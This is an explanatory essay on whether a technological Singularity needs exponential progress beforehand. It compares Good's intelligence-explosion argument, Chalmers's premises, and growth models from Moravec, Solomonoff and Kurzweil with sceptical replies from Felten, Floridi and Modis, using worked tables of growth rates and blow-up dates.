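# Slow approach or sudden take-off: does the Singularity require exponential progress beforehand?

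## What is the Singularity, and what do slow approach and sudden take-off mean?

The Singularity is a hypothetical rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, large enough to transform human affairs. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists had used the word for decades before the heads of the largest AI companies took it up in 2026. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July of that year that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Reporters interpreted the remark in different ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took the word to mean the point at which AI surpasses humans. Ten days later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) took it to mean the point at which machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Either could happen without the other, since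 a machine could surpass people without building a better machine, and machines could speed up AI research while still falling short of people at most other tasks.

Much of the public argument about the Singularity is about the shape of technological progress. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman places humanity on "the long arc of exponential technological progress", a single smooth curve that runs through the present to superintelligence.

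METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of the tasks leading models complete half the time had doubled every seven months since 2019, with length measured by the hours a human expert would need. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), who are sceptical of exponential forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. Such a curve starts out exponential and then flattens, and their fit put the bend at 6 June 2025, already in the past. They wanted to show that the exponential forecasts were fragile, and said they were not making a rigorous forecast of their own. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released did not follow the flattening curve. The essay accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, and objects only that this need not happen at the time someone analyses it.

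All of this concerns the shape of a trend, but the best-known argument for the Singularity, which is based on recursive self-improvement, contains no trend. Altman's essay includes both ideas. A few paragraphs before the smooth curve, he writes that AI tools already help to build better AI, "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The two are easy to confuse, and someone who does so will think that a flattening curve also refutes the argument from self-improvement.

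### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

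The phrase "intelligence explosion" now refers to the feedback process in which each generation of AI designs a more capable successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that Good's wording only implies this repetition, in which a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Good's definition guarantees the first of these steps but leaves open how large the later ones are and whether they shrink.

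In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected an "explosive" development in science, which a note defines as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", not as infinitely fast. Good also expected work on AI to grow exponentially for the next eight years or so, and guessed 1978 as the date. The guess was wrong, but the steps from lizard to Newton to successor don't depend on it.

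### Three schools and nine meanings

The word "singularity" had earlier referred to a different idea. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician, recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". This idea concerned accelerating progress and did not involve intelligent machines. Vernor Vinge (1993), the science-fiction writer who gave the word its modern sense, judged in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the Singularity.

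Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI risk, sorted the different meanings of "Singularity" into three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder one.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil with his "law of accelerating returns", holds that technological advances speed up further advances. It argues that people expect too little change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong form of the thesis is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

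Vinge's school of thought about the Singularity is called the event horizon. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a world with smarter minds in it will differ in kind from the present one. Its stronger claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

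Yudkowsky places himself with Good in the third school, the intelligence explosion. This school holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. On this view, the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits, "though not necessarily on a smooth exponential pathway".

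Yudkowsky remarks that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose a forecaster extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong event horizon, because it predicts what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because once those minds do the research at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, the old doubling time should no longer hold. An argument for the explosion therefore can't assume that Moore's law continues unchanged through it.

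Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Three of them match Yudkowsky's schools. The others are technology that speeds up the development of better technology; the mere emergence of superintelligence; a transition to a new form of organisation; a crisis brought on by growing complexity; the inflexion point of a long S-curve; and infinite progress in finite time. If the Singularity is the inflexion point, it is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, so a critic who says that the curve will soon flatten is predicting the Singularity.

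The meanings also call for different evidence. Historical data on the pace of change are relevant to accelerating change, but Sandberg doubts that they can support or dispute an intelligence explosion, because using such data assumes the process is already under way. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes Good's recursive mechanism as the core sense of the word, whether or not a speed explosion or a "divergence to infinity" comes with it.

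### Four kinds of growth

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, although people often use "exponential" loosely to mean "fast". Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. In super-exponential growth, the percentage added keeps rising. Growth with a finite-time singularity is an extreme case of super-exponential growth, where the quantity exceeds every bound before a definite date. In the table, each kind of growth starts at 1.

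| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Super-exponential (×2, then ×3, ×4 …) | Finite-time singularity at year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

The last column trails the straight line for three years and draws level with it in the fourth. It reaches 60 a month before the end of year 5 and about 1,800 a day before the end. Its yearly growth rises all along, from 25% to 33% to 50% to 100%. A process can thus look slow for most of the way even though its growth rate is rising and it is heading for infinity at a fixed date.

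Most growth models express these cases in one equation, dA/dt = cA^p, where A is the level of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, c is a constant, and the power p (Ord's r) determines how strongly the current level affects that speed. With p = 0, the level has no effect and growth is linear. With p = 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. With any p above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the speed, and A goes to infinity at a finite date. The last column of the table has p = 2 and c = 1/5.

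This equation cannot produce growth like that in the fourth column, which is super-exponential yet finite at every date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) illustrates the consequence. It defines a software intelligence explosion as a sustained rise in the growth rate of AI technology as that technology improves, mentions infinity in finite time as another reasonable definition, and reports that the two are equivalent in its model. Ord shows that they can differ when the equation is more general than a power of A. If dA/dt equals A times the logarithm of A, growth overtakes every exponential, but A never becomes infinite at a finite date. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is therefore super-exponential, but it is not yet evidence of a singularity in the mathematical sense.

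The word "exponential" is also hard to apply to intelligence, because intelligence has no agreed scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and as Ord points out, the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether chess AI made exponential progress therefore depends on the choice of scale. A finite-time singularity depends less on that choice, because a quantity that exceeds every bound by some date also does so on a logarithmic scale.

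### Why few people predict an infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. A model with a vertical asymptote can describe part of a process well but fail near the end, just as an exponential describes the early spread of an epidemic but fails once most people have caught the disease. Limits on hardware, training data or intelligence would slow growth before the critical date. If they do so only after capability has risen by many orders of magnitude, the model will still have correctly described the part that matters to people living through it.

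Sandberg makes the same point with gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain mathematical singularities, which physicists treat as signs of where a theory stops applying, not as reasons to reject it. He also complains that the word has misled people into dismissing the technological Singularity as unphysical because they assume it must involve an infinite quantity.

A measure can even go to infinity harmlessly. If engineers measure an AI system by the average time it works before making a mistake, that average goes to infinity when the system becomes perfectly reliable at its tasks, while its share of correct answers only rises to 100%. Ord uses this example to warn about such measures, including METR's task lengths, because the system might still lack abilities that the tasks didn't test.

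### Approach, threshold and take-off

With the infinity out of the way, the claim that the Singularity needs exponential progress beforehand breaks up into three questions.

The speed of the approach is how fast progress was while people still did most of the work of improving AI. The prior trend is the record of this speed, and it includes Moore's law and METR's doubling times.

There may be no threshold within reach past which one improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. AI might only multiply the speed of AI research by some factor, or the gains might fizzle out after a few rounds; Ord counts both as possible results of recursive self-improvement. Vinge considered the case in which machines never take over design work and expected hardware progress to level off as a result, whereas the usual sceptical argument treats the levelling off as the reason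 self-improvement never takes hold.

The take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it may last weeks or decades. "Slow take-off" and "slow approach" describe different periods, and either can occur without the other.

| | Gradual take-off | Sudden take-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow approach** | Machines gain a little each year, pass the human level, and go on gaining a little each year | Decades of small gains, then a runaway within months of the first machine that can do AI research |
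| **Fast approach** | Capability doubles on a steady schedule both before and after the human level | Capability doubles on a steady schedule up to the human level, then climbs far faster |

Sandberg describes a pure case of slow, gradual approach called "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and eventually surpasses it. The crossing may still feel abrupt, because people notice differences between minds near their own level far more readily than differences between minds well below it. An impression of suddenness is therefore weak evidence of a sudden take-off.

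The other cells have defenders. Altman expects a fast approach and a gradual take-off, in which "the singularity happens bit by bit". The strong claim of Yudkowsky's third school fits anywhere in the right-hand column, since it concerns the strength of the loop and not the years before. Vinge is harder to place. He used the steady growth of computer hardware to date the event between 2005 and 2030, which suggests a fast approach. Yet he also imagined researchers caught off guard, protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic". In that scene, the approach is fast if measured by hardware, which has improved exponentially for decades, but slow if measured by machine intelligence, which has hardly improved.

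## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion need exponential progress beforehand?

The argument for an intelligence explosion does not need exponential progress beforehand. This is easiest to check in the version Chalmers published in 2010, because he split Good's few sentences into numbered premises so that critics would have to say which one they rejected.

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises amount to this:

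1. Before long, AI will exist.
2. Soon after AI exists, AI+ will exist.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, AI++ will exist.

It follows that superintelligence will exist before too long. "Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an effective ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition this narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater.

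### Looking for the exponential

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its intelligence. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Neither reason involves a growth curve. Chalmers mentions scientific progress only to observe that people are "gradually increasing" their understanding of biological machines.

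When critics doubted that anyone could emulate a brain, Chalmers replied with a rough three-century schedule that did not rely on a doubling time. He allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, a second century for any other structure that matters to intelligence, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He had already rejected extrapolating exponential hardware trends to date the Singularity, as some forecasters did. In 2010 he thought that AI lacked the right algorithms, not fast hardware, so such extrapolation was "not a good guide".

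He relies more on the past for the step from AI to AI+, observing that every computing product soon becomes obsolete and that the first human-level AI should be no exception. But his formal argument for this step omits that observation and relies instead on an extendible method, which is a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are. Engineers who arrived at such a method after a century of slow work could extend it just as far as engineers who arrived in ten years. The record of computing supports the claim that AI+ will come soon after AI. Without that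 record, the argument would still support the claim that AI+ will follow, but not that it will follow soon.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and each later machine can do the same. At 10% a generation, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off at about 21% above the start.

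The AI researcher Drew McDermott called Chalmers's argument unsound because the improvements could shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require each generation to improve by at least a fixed amount. McDermott described a way for the premise to be false, but did not find a mistake in the reasoning from it.

The proportionality thesis is about generations and contains no dates. Forty-nine generations take about four years if each lasts a month, and 490 years if each lasts a decade. To get from generations to "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. This does draw on past progress in computing, but only on the speed that hardware has reached by then. A chip of a given speed works equally well as the product of fifty years of doublings or of five hundred years of small gains. (The related argument for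 a "speed explosion", in which computers speed up the design of computers, does usually start from a regular doubling.)

The argument doesn't assume exponential progress beforehand, but it does depend on the proportionality thesis, which is hard to establish. Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This is a single pair, chosen because of how it turned out. It shows that returns to intelligence can be large at one point on the scale, but not that they stay large for 49 generations. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on his article concentrated on the thesis.

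Chalmers also passes on a parody that he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that anyone knows how to train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better. The human brain probably also imposes diminishing returns. These are the right kind of objections, and they apply whether schools have improved slowly or quickly over the past century.

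### The progress that the argument does assume

Machines still have to reach the threshold. Suppose they are at 10 on some scale of research ability and the threshold is 100. If they gain 1 point a year, they reach it in 90 years. If they gain 10 points in the first year and the gain halves every year after that, they never pass 30, and no explosion follows. The argument therefore needs enough total progress, and the shape of the progress curve matters only if it keeps machines below the threshold. Someone who expects AI progress to follow an S-curve has to say how high the curve goes, because machines would still cross the threshold on a curve that would otherwise have levelled off at 120.

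The threshold need not be at the human level. Chalmers points out that a system far less intelligent than a person could start the process if it were good at improving itself, though he thinks it unclear whether such systems exist. His time limits also require a minimum speed. At a hundredth of a point a year, the climb from 10 to 100 takes 9,000 years, which is too slow for "within centuries" but not for the argument without dates.

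### A slow approach that ends in an explosion

Sandberg's linear takeover scenario shows that machines can overtake people without accelerating. If people stay at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 1 a year, machines catch up after 90 years. Their annual growth rate falls throughout, from 10% in the first year to about 1% in the last, so a forecaster who watched only that rate would think progress was stalling.

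Linear takeover has no feedback loop, so machines overtake people without an explosion. A model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg also reviews, adds the loop. People working alone add knowledge at a constant rate, and computers add to it in proportion to their speed, which depends on knowledge. For a long time the computers contribute almost nothing and knowledge grows linearly. Then their contribution becomes the larger one, and knowledge goes to infinity at a finite date.

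This is an imperfect counterexample because Moravec at first assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with knowledge, so hardware follows Moore's law while knowledge grows linearly. But Moravec later weakened that assumption, and Ord reports he found that a quadratic speed-up is enough for a singularity, while a linear one is not.

In a quadratic version, people add 1 unit of knowledge a year and machines add (K/100)² units, where K is the current stock of knowledge. Machines then contribute a hundredth as much as people when K is 10, and as much as people when K is 100.

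| Year | Knowledge | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% a year |
| 50 | 55 | 2.4% a year |
| 79 | 101 | 2% a year |
| 100 | 156 | 2.2% a year |
| 150 | 1,410 | 14% a year |
| 157 | about 126,000 just before the end | no upper limit |

Nothing in this model grows exponentially beforehand. Knowledge rises almost in a straight line for decades, computer speed rises roughly as the square of elapsed time, and the percentage growth rate falls for more than 78 years. The model still goes to infinity shortly after year 157. Real progress would hit some limit first, but the same is true of models with a fast approach.

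### Exponential growth that never explodes

Conversely, growth can be exponential without leading to an explosion, as in a savings account. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, uses this example in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of a series of sceptical blog posts. His imaginary account pays 1% a year, so the balance grows exponentially and doubles about every 70 years. In the next post, Felten remarks that he will never experience a "wealth explosion". The balance reaches a hundred times the original deposit after 463 years, but no year differs in kind from the one before. The account also has a feedback loop, since it pays interest on interest, so progress can feed on itself forever without its growth rate rising.

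A higher rate doesn't change this by itself. By Felten's figures, computing power has grown by 60% a year, or roughly ten-billion-fold in total, while its effects on society have been gradual. He attributes this to sharply diminishing returns in turning computing power into things people value, such as health.

Felten arrives at exponential growth by first ruling out anything faster, arguing that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment under the Princeton CITP post, writing that population once grew at 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Felten was too quick to exclude super-exponential growth, but the savings account example doesn't depend on that exclusion. It shows that growth can be exponential without leading to an explosion.

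Felten also makes a more ambitious argument, aimed at the feedback loop itself. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line for more than thirty years, while the hardware and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. Designing machines might be similar. If machine intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, squaring a machine's intelligence would only double its speed as a designer. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T log T, "barely more than linear". Felten admits that nobody can know whether machine design works this way, but he finds it very plausible because of his background in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

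This directly contradicts the proportionality thesis, and if it is right, Good was wrong to write "unquestionably". But the chess record is weak evidence for it. People designed those chess programs, and a stronger program did nothing to help them design the next one. The straight line therefore shows how playing strength responds to more computing power, not how research ability would grow if each program helped design its successor.

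The choice of scale is also a problem, because Elo is logarithmic. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten defended it as the natural choice because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. That is a good reason to rank people by Elo, but the relevant scale for a feedback loop is the amount of useful research a machine does, which chess classes don't measure. If Felten's T log T describes a logarithmic score like Elo, the underlying quantity grows roughly as T to the power T, which overtakes every exponential. Neither the score nor the underlying quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, so his model rules out a finite-time singularity more firmly than it rules out very fast growth.

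### The earlier pace sets the date

The growth equation from the previous section, dA/dt = cA^p, separates the two issues. Let g be the percentage rate at which capability is growing when it reaches the threshold, and suppose that the equation holds from then on. Ord finds the date of a singularity by adding up the time that each small gain takes, from the starting level all the way to infinity. If p is above 1, each successive doubling takes less time than the last, by a constant factor, and the total is finite:

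T = 1/(g(p − 1))

If p is 1 or less, the total is infinite. The earlier pace enters the formula only through g.

| Growth rate at the threshold | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | never | 1,000 years | 100 years | 50 years |
| 10% a year | never | 100 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 20% a year | never | 50 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |

Raising g makes a blow-up happen sooner but can't cause one where it would otherwise never happen. A slow field with strong feedback can also blow up as soon as a fast one with weak feedback. For example, growth of 1% with p = 3 and growth of 20% with p = 1.1 both take 50 years to blow up.

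Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to a much faster case in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, which makes g about 15% a month, and a p of 1.39, the blow-up comes after 16.65 months. They offer these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

They mainly study what happens when improvements arrive at random instead of smoothly. In their model, an explosion is still certain if p is above 1 and impossible otherwise, as in the smooth equation. Chance only makes the date uncertain. This result assumes that every improvement is positive and independent of the others, so it does not cover setbacks such as a war.

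The growth rate can also jump at the threshold. Suppose that capability has been growing by 1% a year and that automation makes research ten times faster overnight. With p = 2, the wait falls from 100 years to 10, so slow progress over the previous century would be a poor guide to the next decade. With p = 1, the same jump shortens the doubling time from about 70 years to 7, and growth stays exponential. Ord warns that even this could be dangerous, since society would have to absorb a decade's worth of progress every year.

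"Never" in the table means that capability never becomes infinite, but superintelligence requires much less than that. With p = 1 and growth of 20% a year, capability reaches a hundred times its starting level in 23 years. With p = 2 and growth starting at 1% a year, it takes 50 years to double, 90 to reach ten times the starting level and 99 to reach a hundred times, which is 76 years later than in the exponential case. The earlier pace therefore matters to anyone who cares mainly about when machines will far surpass people, even though it doesn't determine whether an explosion occurs.

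The formula also assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, capability never becomes infinite, although it can still grow faster than any exponential.

### Is a logical possibility worth anything?

Anyone can write down an equation in which slow progress ends in an explosion, but the equation is not evidence that this will happen. The philosopher Floridi made a similar objection in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), where he called superintelligence a "mere logical possibility". There is also no contradiction in supposing that a relative you never heard of has just died and left you $10 million, but that is no reason to expect the money. Floridi also objected to the appeal to Moore's law, because a curve that starts out exponential can turn into an S-curve.

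Floridi is right that we shouldn't expect an explosion just because it is conceivable. But the models above are counterexamples to a different claim, that an explosion requires exponential progress beforehand. One coherent case of an explosion without such progress is enough to refute that claim. In Floridi's own example, the unknown relative is a terrible reason to expect $10 million, but a good counterexample to the claim that people can only become rich by saving for decades.

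So Floridi's S-curve counts against forecasts that extend Moore's law, but it counts against Good's argument only if the curve flattens below the threshold. Likewise, a believer in the Singularity who points to decades of doubling has not yet given evidence for the proportionality thesis.

Whether an explosion is at all likely is a separate question, and Floridi is right to demand evidence for it. Part of his own case looks weaker now. He wrote that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering real AI, but Li and colleagues cite more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model produced in 2026. Those manuscripts are evidence of how close machines are to human level, but much weaker evidence about the value of p. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and other defenders have not supported their assumptions about growth.

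Past progress can still be informative despite this logical independence. The table varies g and p separately, but in reality they may have a common cause. Machines that do research could transform a field that progresses slowly because only a handful of people work on it. But if progress is slow because every discovery makes the next one harder to find, the machines would run into the same difficulty.

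## Which versions of the Singularity do rest on a past trend?

Good's argument doesn't require exponential progress, but several other well-known arguments for the Singularity start from a past trend. Ray Kurzweil extends a curve of technological progress into the future. Ray Solomonoff and the young Yudkowsky started from the falling price of computing and asked what happens once computers do the research. Other writers have extrapolated from thousands of years of growth in the world's population and economy. Some of these arguments are weakened much more than others if the trend doesn't hold.

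### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage produces better methods, which help produce the next stage, so the pace of progress rises exponentially. As computers become more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving them, and Kurzweil concludes that the exponential growth rate itself grows exponentially. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but a new method then takes over and growth continues. Kurzweil calls this change a paradigm shift.

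Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations per second a thousand dollars bought. Over that time computing passed through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Moore's law covers only the last of these technologies. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

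Kurzweil also estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If that rate of doubling stayed constant, the twenty-first century would bring about 15,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He puts the figure at about 20,000 because he expects the doubling to speed up.

The mathematics behind the law is short. Computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. This gives ordinary exponential growth. To match the rising growth rate in his chart, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, which grows exponentially on a schedule of its own and multiplies the effect of computing power on knowledge. The result is a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. (The formula he prints as the solution is slower than that, with a growth rate that rises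 in a straight line, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

A double exponential never becomes infinite. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, accepts this and writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Sandberg finds it unclear why spending should follow its own schedule in the model, since a richer and more knowledgeable economy would presumably spend more on computers. With that feedback, the model would have a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil gave reasons to avoid one in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes. He found it hard to justify making knowledge grow in proportion to a power of itself above 1. He thought a network with n users is worth about n log n, because each user's benefit rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. He also considered infinite information so unlikely that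 he tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential, and therefore a mathematical singularity.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billion-fold by merging with it. He believes his law makes this inevitable.

Nothing unusual happens to Kurzweil's curve in 2045. His formula for computing power per thousand dollars has a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000 and about 8 months in 2045. The Singularity is a certain height on the curve, so its date depends on the growth rate in every year before it. In 2001, for example, he expected a thousand dollars to buy the computing power of all human brains together by about 2049. If the doubling time had stayed at one year from 2000 onwards, the date would move to 2056.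 With a doubling time of two years, it would move to 2112, and if growth levelled off below that amount of computing power, the milestone would never be reached.

### Do S-curves refute the law?

The usual criticism, which Floridi made, is that exponential growth can turn into an S-curve. Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* gives oil production and world population as examples, both from the physicist Theodore Modis, and adds that Gordon Moore said in 2005 that his law could not hold indefinitely.

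Kurzweil agrees with Moore. He writes that Moore's law, like the growth of every other single technology, follows an S-curve, and that a new curve begins as the old one flattens. The disagreement is about the time between curves. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, replies that growth is slow between successive S-curves. Short periods of slow growth don't harm the long-run trend, but Kurzweil has no mechanism that makes the next technology arrive on time. His evidence is four past cases in which it did, all from computing.

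Modis also tested the trend as a whole. According to Sandberg, he collected turning points in the history of the universe from various sources and found that a single large S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and found that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2013), Modis objected that an exponential would put more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. In his later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that the three milestones an exponential would have put in 2008, 2015 and 2018 did not appear. The S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033.

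These missing milestones are weak evidence, because choosing milestones is a matter of judgment. Someone who wanted to defend the exponential trend could add the AI systems of the past few years. Sandberg warns that such lists contain too little data, that people remember recent events better than old ones, and that it is easy to choose events that fit. These problems affect both Kurzweil's list and Modis's S-curve.

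Continuous measurements are harder to choose selectively, and they count against Kurzweil's claim that his law covers all technology. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, found that the number of US patents rose especially fast until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since, whereas Kurzweil's law requires a growth rate that keeps rising. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Across countries and periods, they found strong evidence that it rises by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage, which corresponds to p = 0 in the growth equation dA/dt = cA^p. Kurzweil could answer that these measures miss most of what happens in information technology, but his law would then cover only information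 technology.

If the trend fails, Kurzweil can no longer support his dates or his claim that the Singularity is inevitable. But his essay also contains a version of Good's argument, which would survive. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than a human scientist, who use their intelligence to make themselves more intelligent still. A broken trend would be a reason to doubt that such scientists will exist by 2045, but not to doubt that they would improve themselves if they did exist.

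### When the researchers run on the computers

The speed explosion uses the trend differently. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing power halves every four years and that computer scientists cause the fall. He estimated that at most several thousand creative people were responsible for progress in the field, and asked what would happen once equally capable machines joined them.

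His model has two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be yearly spending on machine researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the upper equation, a given amount of money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the lower one, researchers make computing cheaper at a rate proportional to their number. Solomonoff set A at about 0.17, so a community of size 1 halves the price every four years and a community of size 2 halves it every two years.

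Under these equations together, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any spending above zero. With R = 1, which is enough to buy a second community in a year at the starting price, this takes 4.6 years. Cutting spending to a tenth of that lengthens the time to only 11 years, and cutting it to a hundredth lengthens it to only 21.5 years.

To put dollar figures on the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025, which he took as his starting point. With a budget of $10 million a year, the model would then reach the infinity 11 years later, in about 2036. He didn't believe in the infinity, but thought that the community could easily grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

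The falling price of computing makes the machines affordable and then keeps the loop going once they are at work. If the machines became affordable on schedule but the price then stopped falling, A would be zero and the same budget would buy a tenth of a community every year. The community would double in ten years and be 11 times its original size after a hundred, which is useful but not an explosion. Solomonoff saw this weakness. He called the continued exponential fall in cost the critical part of his equations, and observed that it had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

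Yudkowsky's version from 1996, which Chalmers quotes, leaves out the budget. Computing speed doubles every two years of work, as the researchers experience them. Once the researchers run on the computers, each doubling of speed also halves the calendar time they need for the next one. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 4 years.

This sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and growth becomes infinite after 8 years. If each needs twice as much work, the researchers' added speed only offsets the added work, so every doubling takes 2 years and growth stays exponential. If each needs three times as much, the doublings slow down, taking 2 years, then 3, then 4.5. A forecaster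 therefore needs to know how the work per doubling changes. A steady Moore's law doesn't show this, because an industry can keep the time per doubling constant by hiring more engineers as the work increases.

The record also comes from engineers whose thinking never sped up. *Sustained Strong Recursion* imagines that Intel's engineers receive computers from 2018, sealed so that they can't copy the design. The essay argues that expecting Moore's law to speed up tenfold would be very wrong, because the engineers would run their simulations faster but still think about the results at human speed. Decades of faster computers have thus tested only a weak form of the loop.

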